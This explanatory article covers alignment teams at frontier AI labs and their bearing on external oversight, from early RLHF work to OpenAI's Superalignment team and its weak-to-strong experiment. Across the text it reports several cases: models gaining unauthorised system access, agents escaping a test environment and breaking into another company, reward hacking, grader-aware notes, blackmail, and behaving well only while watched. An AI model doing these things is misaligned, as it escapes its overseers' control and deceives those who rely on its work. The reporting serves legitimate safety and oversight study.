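# Alignment teams inside frontier AI companies and their effect on outside oversight

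## What alignment teams do and why the timing of their work matters

An alignment team is a group of researchers inside an AI company who try to make its models pursue what developers and users intend, including on work that people cannot check. Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since the late 2010s, much of the world's alignment expertise has gathered inside these companies, which also decide how much outsiders see of their models. Where alignment researchers work therefore matters to external oversight, which is scrutiny of a developer by people it does not employ, such as government agencies, independent evaluators, academics and the press.

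### How a developer makes a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights in stages, and nobody writes the behaviour by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in order.

Staff first collect and filter an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples and, for text, learns to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no settled way of using it. Post-training, which needs less computing power ("compute") and more human labour, turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. The developer fine-tunes it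 on chosen examples and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards some outputs and penalises others. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Scores can come from people, another AI model, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Researchers call a task together with its scoring rule an environment.

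Finally, the developer adds filters and tools, tests the whole system and releases it, then continues to monitor and update it. A model is often in use before its public release. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company used Claude Mythos Preview for its own research and engineering before any customer had it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed another model, which it had not released and which was more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Outsiders know least about models that have not been released.

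### What an alignment team adds at each stage

Alignment researchers can study and change a model's training data before pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. Pretraining on existing discussion of AI made the models do worse on alignment tests when a prompt cast them as an AI assistant, while adding text about well-behaved AI improved their scores. The improvement persisted after post-training. Frontier models are far larger, so it is still unclear how strong the effect would be in them.

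Most of an alignment team's daily work happens during post-training. Alignment researchers write examples and principles for the model to learn from, and they check training environments for opportunities for reward hacking, where a model collects the reward without doing the task. They also screen what the model writes during training. Anthropic groups its alignment team's work into "alignment training" and "evaluation and oversight".

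Testing continues up to and after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, for Claude Mythos 5.1, experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand and generated tens of thousands more in targeted tests. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, explained in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that the company's safety policy mandates internal review.

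An alignment team is concerned with harmful model behaviour that neither the developer nor the user intended. Other teams handle neighbouring problems. Misuse prevention deals with people who want the model's help in doing harm, such as building a weapon. Content policy settles how a product should respond on subjects like elections or self-harm. Security staff guard against theft of the weights and intrusion into the company's systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects. Anthropic's risk update leaves out deliberate misuse and honest mistakes by the model.

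In practice, alignment and security problems overlap. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor containment, which is a security failure. It also names two alignment failures: the models discounted evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

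### Human feedback and scalable oversight

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made chatbots usable, and much alignment work starts from its limits. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people mark which they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then uses its predictions as the score in reinforcement learning. Raters can judge a recipe or a short summary well enough. But when they review ten thousand lines of code with a subtle flaw, or a proof beyond their training, they will approve whatever looks right, so the training rewards answers that look right, even when they are wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a four-year research programme, says that RLHF relies on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than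 they are.

Scalable oversight refers to methods for getting past this limit, so that people can supervise AI work too difficult for them to judge unaided, usually with help from other AI systems. In debate, two AI systems argue over a hard question and narrow their disagreement to a point small enough for a weaker judge to settle. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) explains the idea's basis in complexity theory, where a limited verifier can check claims about computations it could not carry out itself. Amplification and recursive reward modelling break a hard evaluation into simpler ones that people can manage, then combine the results. Process supervision rewards each sound step of reasoning instead of the final answer alone. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites evidence that it can do better than outcome-only scoring in mathematics.

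It is unclear how well these methods will work as AI systems grow stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier study that measured oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden backdoors in code. Debate did best at a fixed gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen, but every method's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there was no documented case of a frontier developer using such protocols in production. Cruder forms of AI assistance are in routine use. Anthropic, for example, has one Claude model read another's training transcripts and flag those in which the other model reasons about who is grading it.

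### The timing argument

Some people conclude from all this that alignment experts need to be inside a developer early. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Many flaws are easiest to correct before or during training.
2. Correcting them takes weights, training data and large amounts of compute, which the developer holds.
3. Some training run may produce a model that largely settles whether later AI systems stay under human control. This is the decisive training run.
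4. Experts must therefore be in place, with working tools, before that run begins.

Anthropic's own record gives decent support to the claim about early correction. In February 2026, during reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty. Staff discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. In April they froze changes to the production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults ranging from reward hacks to broken tasks. Some flaws still got through, in part because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors.

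Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating, to see what such flaws can lead to. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated infrastructure and tampered with its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models went nearly as far. The amount of exposure to flawed environments was artificial, and the company was testing the value of its own precautions, but the comparison links a fault in training to behaviour well outside the training tasks.

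After training, a developer can still retrain the model, filter its outputs, restrict who uses it or, unless the weights have been published for download, withdraw it. But flaws are harder to find by then. Anthropic's risk update distinguishes misalignment that leaves signs in post-training data, such as a learned habit of cheating on tests, from misalignment that does not. A bad pattern from pretraining can survive later training, which Anthropic believes is why Claude models resorted to blackmail in some situations. Training examples that look harmless individually can together teach the model a bad general lesson. In the worst case, a model deliberately behaves well while it is observed, and neither the training data nor a final round of tests would reliably expose the misalignment.

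Fully correcting a model requires a place inside the company, because only someone with control of the training run can roll it back. It is less clear that detecting problems does. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing exercise in which a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send it queries did not. The paper's own experiments separately varied an auditor's model access, number of queries and computing capacity. Access mattered most for catching a developer that passed off false responses as its model's own, while queries and compute mattered more for measuring unfair treatment of two groups. For spotting lies by four language models, access to one layer of internal activity brought most of the benefit. The first two tasks used small classifiers, so the numbers will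 not carry over directly to frontier models. Still, outsiders can apparently make up for some missing access with other resources.

The idea of a decisive run is the most contested part. Its strong form comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. As *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* restates it, alignment has to work the first time an AI system operates at a dangerous level of intelligence, because failure at that point kills everyone and leaves nobody to try again. Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) examines the claim and ties the critical moment to the first AI system that could disempower humanity if it tried. From then on, safety depends on what the system chooses to do, because limits on its abilities no longer protect anyone.

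Carlsmith doubts that such a moment has to come for any single system, and thinks people should work to prevent it by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist. He thinks it is harder to avoid a point at which many AI systems could take over together. If a critical moment does come, people may not recognise it, and more such moments may follow. He also rejects the claim that people can't learn anything beforehand. Engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt because they had learned enough from lower-stakes work. For Carlsmith, the main question is whether people can learn about stronger AI systems in the same way by studying weaker ones, since the stronger systems might actively resist being studied. Others object mainly to the confidence of the strong claim. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* grants that an AI takeover is plausible but disputes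 Yudkowsky's estimate that it is more than 98% likely.

Nobody knows how soon a decisive run might happen. One route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said in 2026 that this was "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

Two further assumptions deserve more attention. The first is that experts inside a company can change or stop a run. Anthropic gave up three days of training and later accepted a month-long freeze on changes to its environments, but it is unclear whether any developer would abandon months of work with a rival close behind. The second is that only employees can be close enough to help. If no one can recognise the decisive run in advance, a single inspection before release may well come too late, which is as much a reason to give outsiders continuous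 access as to hire more insiders.

### What outside overseers need

Each form of external oversight depends on the developer in a different way. In the table below, an embedded evaluator is a member of an outside organisation who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee.

| Overseer | Access and information | Expertise | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes and regulators | Models before release, notice of internal use, incident reports | Technical staff who can run tests and question the developer's account | Authority to warn the public and act on findings |
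| Independent evaluators and auditors | Model internals, training records, staff interviews | Skill in AI testing, security and governance | Control over methods and conclusions, with narrow redactions |
| Embedded evaluators | Near-employee access to systems, documents and discussions | Familiarity with the company's tools | A right to report that the host cannot veto |
| Academics | Research access or downloadable weights, plus compute | Experience with models near the frontier | Legal protection for good-faith research |
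| Press | Public documents and staff who are free to talk | Sources who can interpret technical claims | Protection for those sources |

Developers hold most of these things and have reasons to limit access to them, including trade secrets and the risk that someone steals the weights. Brundage and colleagues found that a company that grants non-public access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that an auditor without technical information can judge whether a safeguard looks sensible on paper but not whether it works.

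Outside investigators can face tight restrictions, as they did after a 2026 incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

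Outside evaluators do find problems that developers miss. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, but according to the model's system card, external evaluators, not internal tests, caught the recent cybersecurity incidents and a milder case in which the new model read files outside its test environment.

A law or a contract can compel a developer to hand over access and documents. Expertise is harder to supply, because the researchers best able to tell whether a training run has gone wrong are often the ones frontier developers most want to hire. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep technical knowledge as well as independence, with cooling-off periods for anyone who moves between a developer and an auditor in either direction. Only a limited number of people could meet that standard. When one of them joins an alignment team, the move may add to safety, but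 it may also deprive outside overseers of someone they need.

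## The first safety teams and the founding of Anthropic, 2016 to 2022

By the end of 2016, safety researchers worked at both DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in San Francisco in late 2015. The field was so small that the two groups wrote papers together and sometimes hired each other's people.

### The groups at DeepMind and OpenAI

In late 2016 DeepMind hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into its AI safety group. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Business Insider, which reported the hires, could not establish when the group had formed. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, took part in the group's research. DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful* divides the company's technical safety work into specification, robustness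 and assurance. Roughly, these mean giving a system the right objective, keeping it safe in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, and being able to monitor and control it once it is running.

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI from Google in mid-2016 and oversaw much of its early safety research, while Paul Christiano led work on learning from human feedback. Amodei also helped direct the company's research as a whole, including the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, so he was responsible for making models both safer and more powerful.

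The best-known work of this period, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017), came from both OpenAI and DeepMind. Its aim was to train AI systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it or write a formula for it. Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI, and Leike, Legg and Miljan Martic were at DeepMind. The remaining author, Tom Brown, later helped to found Anthropic.

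Their method was an early form of RLHF. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked closer to the goal. A neural network learned to predict these choices by assigning each clip a total reward, *R*. It treated the probability that a person would prefer clip 1 to clip 2 as

exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

The gap between two players' chess ratings similarly predicts who will win. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that a contractor had answered at random, since people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. A second network controlled the game player or simulated robot and learned to maximize the predicted reward. New comparisons kept arriving during training, which stopped this network from exploiting errors in the predictions.

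The system's tasks were Atari games and simulated robotics. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of what it did, but it learned most of the tasks from at most a few hours of their time. On some tasks it did better with their feedback than with the true score. With about an hour of feedback, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Within five years, RLHF had become the main technique for aligning the language models OpenAI sold, according to the company's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). OpenAI had used about 20,000 hours of human feedback to produce InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. People preferred it to a pretrained model 100 times larger, and the extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

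*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda by Leike, Legg and others at DeepMind, addressed what to do when people cannot judge an AI system's work. It proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants trained on easier tasks help people evaluate harder ones. Leike took this approach with him to OpenAI, where by 2022 it was the basis of the company's main work on AI-assisted evaluation.

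### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In the autumn of 2017, an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could coordinate the other AI companies and eventually act as a link between them and the US government. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, saw a way to raise money by selling artificial general intelligence (AGI) to governments, specifically the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered resigning, according to a Wall Street Journal account that To Vima republished.

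OpenAI's charter, which the software blogger Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, contained a more sober version of the coordination idea. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

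This was an early plan to pool expertise before a decisive training run. The leading project would gain OpenAI's researchers and perhaps its computers, and could go more slowly because it had one less rival. Two years would also give the researchers time to learn the leading project's systems.

The clause left OpenAI to decide for itself whether a rival cared enough about safety and how close it was to succeeding, though rivals usually keep that sort of information secret. No other company had made the same promise. The clause was also written for a race with a clear leader, so it offers little guidance when several companies are close together, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are in 2026. If it had worked, it would have put more of the world's alignment experts inside one company without giving anyone outside a way to check their work.

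Amodei put the clause at the top of his safety demands when OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had obtained the power to veto a merger with a rival, according to Tech Brew, which summarised a New Yorker investigation based partly on Amodei's notes. In a further passage, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied that the veto provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this. OpenAI could presumably still have helped a rival in ways short of a merger, the most complete form of pooling.

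In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the promise among the features of the company's structure meant to encourage a good outcome. That November, after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board discussed a merger with Anthropic. No merger followed, but the talks came up in later testimony, which Drew covered in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

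The principles that Altman (2026) set out in *Our principles* in April 2026 omit the promise, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman instead expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. The old charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company had dropped the promise from its current principles without openly withdrawing it. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. Such standards let companies coordinate on safety while still competing and keeping their own experts.

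### Two ways out of OpenAI

Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020. The company's *Organizational update* announced that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". Nearly a dozen others went with Amodei and his sister Daniela, who had worked on engineering management and helped lead the language-model project. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion from the time, lists many of them, including Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Ben Mann and Amanda Askell. Their new company, Anthropic, announced $124 million in funding in May 2021 and described its goal as research towards more capable, general and reliable AI systems.

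Anthropic's founders gave safety as their reason for leaving OpenAI. In his last weeks there, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, from "public-good" companies, which study AI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes the Financial Times, which traced the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment.

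The Wall Street Journal, relying on interviews with people at both companies, also described years of quarrels about power and credit. Amodei had fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project and felt that his own contributions got too little credit from Altman. When Altman came to his house to persuade him to stay, Amodei said that he would have to report directly to the board and that he could not work with Brockman. Reporting to the board would have given him more power, but also a way to raise safety concerns without going through Altman. The two motives are hard to separate and probably reinforced each other.

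Christiano announced his own departure in January 2021, and some participants in the online discussion wondered what alignment research OpenAI had left. Leike, who had spent four years at DeepMind, joined OpenAI in early 2021 and took over its alignment team (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). Because OpenAI hired the team's new leader from another developer, the change did not increase the number of experts outside the labs.

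Christiano did add to that supply by founding the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does not build frontier models. ARC first did theoretical research on how to make a model report what it knows, even when a false answer would look better to the person judging it. In 2022 it started a second team, ARC Evals, under Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI. This team tested whether models could do dangerous things, such as acquire money or copy themselves onto other computers. It separated from ARC in 2023 and became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

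Anthropic's founders and Christiano had worked on many of the same problems at OpenAI, but they ended up with very different resources. Anthropic could try a safety idea on its own large models and change how it trained the next one. To pay for those models it needed investors and later customers, and it became another competitor in the race that OpenAI's charter had warned about. Christiano's ARC had no product to protect and did not join the race. It also had no frontier model, so its evaluators could test only what developers gave them access to, and they could not force a company to act on the results.

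The two routes have since become less separate. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, METR and other outside organisations began assessing OpenAI's models from inside the company in November 2026. Christiano had returned to OpenAI that September as a member of the nonprofit board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge every AI developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

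### OpenAI's 2022 plan

Under Leike, OpenAI settled on a three-part plan, which he published with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu in August 2022. The first part was RLHF. They expected it to be insufficient for AGI but thought it was worth perfecting because the more ambitious methods build on it.

The second was to train AI systems that help people evaluate other AI systems. OpenAI had already trained a model to summarise books chapter by chapter, so that someone who had not read a book could judge a summary of the whole. Another model browsed the web for quotations to help people check facts. A third criticised its own answers, and people who saw its criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. The criticisms also helped people find flaws in summaries that the researchers had asked others to make plausible but wrong. People could eventually check all these tasks themselves, so the researchers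 could tell that the help was real, but they did not yet know whether it would work on tasks that nobody could check.

The third and most ambitious part was to build AI that does alignment research. Leike and his co-authors doubted that anyone would soon find a solution that would work however capable AI systems became. They aimed instead for a system that could make progress on alignment faster than people can, and then help to align its successors. They argued that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, so people could move from doing the research to reviewing it. They also argued that the system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, which should make it easier to align than a general-purpose system or one much smarter than people. They hoped to eventually hand over "almost all of the cognitive labor".

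OpenAI acknowledged that its approach could fail in several ways. AI assistance might amplify small biases in the assistant, and lessons from InstructGPT might not carry over if AI advanced in sudden jumps. It also said it was underinvesting in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In the worst case, the least capable model able to help with alignment would already be dangerous if misaligned, so people would have to solve much of the problem before AI could help them. OpenAI promised to share its alignment research when that was safe, and to give outside alignment researchers access to any model that proved useful for their work.

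### Did safety work speed up AI?

People worried about AI risk had criticised OpenAI almost from the start. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* recalled that the people who first raised the alarm had wanted alignment work to come before any rush to make AI more powerful, and argued that OpenAI's existence made the danger worse.

By 2022 there was more specific evidence for this view. RLHF, a safety technique, had also made language models far more useful and easier to sell. Amodei had wanted stronger language models partly to move human-feedback training beyond toy problems. Safety staff also took the idea of scaling with them when they changed companies. Geoffrey Irving, a research lead in OpenAI's safety group, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo there in favour of larger language models. Some critics also worried that a respected safety team would reassure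 the researchers and managers around it, who would then take more risks.

OpenAI responded that safety researchers need the best models. It wrote in its charter that a company without leading capabilities could not do enough through advocacy alone. *Planning for AGI and beyond* stated that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models, but also that safety had to progress faster relative to capabilities. People at the company argued that better hardware and research elsewhere were driving most of the progress, so holding back would gain little time.

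The early research only partly supports the answer. Christiano and colleagues needed only Atari games and simulated robots to show that learning from human preferences could work. But some of InstructGPT's faults emerged only when people used it. Some customers found its writing much less creative than that of the original models, a problem OpenAI had not noticed on public benchmarks. Researchers need access to a widely used model to find such faults, but they don't have to work for the company that built it.

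The argument about speed is hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened without these teams. Another company might well have developed RLHF a year or two later. The 2022 plan made the problem more serious, since an AI system that can run alignment experiments can probably run other machine-learning experiments too. In a March 2022 post, which *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes, Leike had conceded it was plausible that a system very similar to the one he wanted would speed up AI progress more than it would speed up alignment.

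## The Superalignment plan and its main experiment, 2023

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to pursue the most ambitious part of its 2022 plan, and promised it a share of the company's compute. OpenAI wanted the team to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years. The company thought superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive by 2030 and could lead to human extinction.

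Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders, led the team with Leike. Most of the previous alignment team joined them, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that the team had about 20 people that summer and was hiring. He particularly wanted machine-learning researchers, including people who had never worked on alignment. Nobody knew when superintelligence would arrive, so the team chose four years as an ambitious deadline that it thought it could meet.

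OpenAI said that solving the problem would include convincing the machine-learning and safety communities that it had been solved. Leike expected to need outside experts and auditors to agree, because "it's so easy to convince yourself that you did a good job". The plan concentrated alignment researchers inside one company, but it also needed people elsewhere who could judge their work.

### How the team planned to automate alignment research

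OpenAI wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on large amounts of compute. As in the 2022 plan, this system would help people align its successors, one generation at a time, an approach researchers call bootstrapping. Leike thought each step would be much easier than aligning a vastly smarter system all at once.

In a July 2023 interview with Filan, Leike described two kinds of task he wanted to hand over to AI. The first was ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and looking at the results. He expected AI developers to automate this whatever his team did. The second required judgement about alignment itself, such as choosing an experiment that would improve scalable oversight or deciding what to do after finishing a paper. Superalignment would concentrate on automating the second kind and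 on making the system trustworthy enough to use.

Leike hoped that AI would eventually do 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks. If people did only one task in a hundred, they could in principle get about a hundred times as much done. In 2023 this was a long way off. The team had tried using GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for research help and had fine-tuned it on alignment data, but it was not very useful. Researchers ran more serious tests of the idea with AI agents in 2026.

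OpenAI split the job of aligning the first automated researcher into three steps: develop a training method that works on tasks people struggle to judge, validate the resulting model, and stress-test the whole process.

The training method combined scalable oversight with research on generalisation. For scalable oversight, Leike wanted measurements that would work when no expert knew the right answer. A researcher can take a piece of code, have a person or a model add a subtle bug, and count how often reviewers find it with and without AI help. Another measurement uses two copies of the same model, one trained to tell sound code from flawed code and the other asked to describe any flaws. If the first copy often detects flawed code when the second fails to point out the flaw, the model contains information that its written criticisms leave out. Leike called this difference the discriminator-critique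 gap, and a large gap would mean that the AI assistant was a poor overseer.

Generalisation research studies what a model learns from cases people can check and how it then behaves in cases they cannot. If people penalise a model for every bug they find in its code, it might learn to avoid all bugs or only the bugs that people find. Both habits fit the training data equally well, so researchers cannot tell from the data alone which one the model has learned.

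The team planned to validate models by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for worrying patterns inside the network. Leike insisted on keeping validation methods separate from training methods, because once a model has been trained to pass a test, passing it is little evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. He particularly wanted to reserve interpretability for validation, since training a model to look harmless under interpretability tools would probably make the tools useless.

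OpenAI had already automated a simple kind of interpretability. Its researchers recorded how strongly each neuron in GPT-2 responded to different pieces of text, and GPT-4 wrote an explanation of what the neuron detected. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity on new text, and the researchers scored the explanation by how closely the predictions matched the real activity. They ran this on roughly 300,000 neurons and found one that responded to Canada-related concepts. Most of the explanations were poor, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

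For the stress test, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods caught them. The hidden behaviour could be harmless, and Leike suggested a model that secretly tries to run a Python function that does nothing. Because the researchers would know the hidden behaviour, they could count how often it escaped detection and compare the model's internal workings with those of a normal model. Leike warned that the team would have to be careful not to create the danger it was studying. A model trained to deceive may also be easier to catch than one that became deceptive by accident, so success on the test would give only limited reassurance.

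### What 20% of compute meant

OpenAI worded its compute pledge in two ways on the same page. At the top, it promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", and further down it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence.

The words "to date" limit the pledge to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Leike said this included everything the company could already use or had placed purchase orders for. "Over the next four years" then most naturally describes when OpenAI would use the compute. The South China Morning Post, however, reported that the company would dedicate 20% of the computing power it "has secured over the next four years", which suggests a share of future purchases too. Others left out the date and wrote of 20% of OpenAI's compute.

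Even when "to date" is read correctly, the pledge could refer to chips or to the work they do. Reserving a fifth of the chips for four years would provide far more computing than spreading a fifth of one year's work over four years. Fortune's sources said that the team never received anything close to the promised amount (Fortune, 2024). Fortune also reported that nobody told the team how to count it. One source listed three possibilities: 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year.

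For example, suppose that everything OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, that all the chips on order had already been delivered, and that the company's total capacity tripled at the start of each later year. OpenAI would then have 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units in the four years, or 4,000 altogether. The percentages below are shares of the company's total compute in the same period.

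| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of July 2023 capacity, every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 (2%) |
| A fifth of one year's July 2023 capacity, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| The same amount, mostly in year 4 | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 (0.5%) |
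| A fifth of all compute as the company grows | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 (20%) |

The most generous reading gives 40 times as much compute as the least generous, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "to date". Among the readings in which the company reserves chips, the most natural one has alignment research starting with a fifth of the company's compute and ending with less than a hundredth.

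Leike thought people should compare the pledge with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, not with its spending on more capable models. By that standard, it was much more than a threefold increase. He was also confident that the team could get more compute if it had a good plan for using it. But he added that the pledged compute was for solving the alignment problem and not necessarily for his team. Another group might use much of it to scale up a method that Superalignment had developed.

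OpenAI's announcement did not disclose how much compute the company had, define a unit for measuring it or specify which projects would count. Outsiders therefore could not have told from the announcement whether OpenAI was keeping its large compute pledge.

### A weak model teaches a strong one

The team published its main experiment in December 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues). The researchers wanted to study how people might supervise AI smarter than themselves. No such AI existed, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger model in place of the superhuman AI.

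A strong model might copy its weak teacher, including the teacher's mistakes. The researchers hoped it would outperform the teacher because a large pretrained model may already have the knowledge it needs. For instance, if it can write complicated code, it probably also contains information about whether that code does what the user asked. The teacher would then have to draw out an existing ability, which should be easier than teaching a new one.

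The experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct answers. This was the weak teacher.
2. The teacher labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned a large model on those labels. This was the student.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score was the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model could do.

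All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The "GPT-2-level" teacher that Burns and colleagues describe is a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

They measured success with performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling that the student closes:

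PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%. The student closed 15 points of a 30-point gap, so its PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. Because PGR is a ratio, it does not show how many mistakes remain. In this example, a student with a PGR of 0.8 would still be wrong 16% of the time.

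The researchers used three kinds of task. For the first, they turned 22 standard language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best next move. The third used the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, and the model had to predict which of two answers a person preferred.

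Students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different margins. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level teacher, and larger students recovered more than smaller ones. In chess, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when teacher and student were close in size, and almost none with the smallest teachers. Larger chess students recovered a smaller share from a given teacher, and some strong students with very weak teachers played worse than the same model without any fine-tuning.

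Reward modelling, the closest of the three tasks to how developers align chatbots, had the worst results. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was not much smaller. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

### Ways to improve on the teacher

The biggest improvement came from a change to the training objective. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student is penalised only for disagreeing with the teacher. Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which favours confident answers from the student even when the teacher disagrees:

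loss = (1 − α) × CE(*s*, *w*) + α × CE(*s*, *ŝ*)

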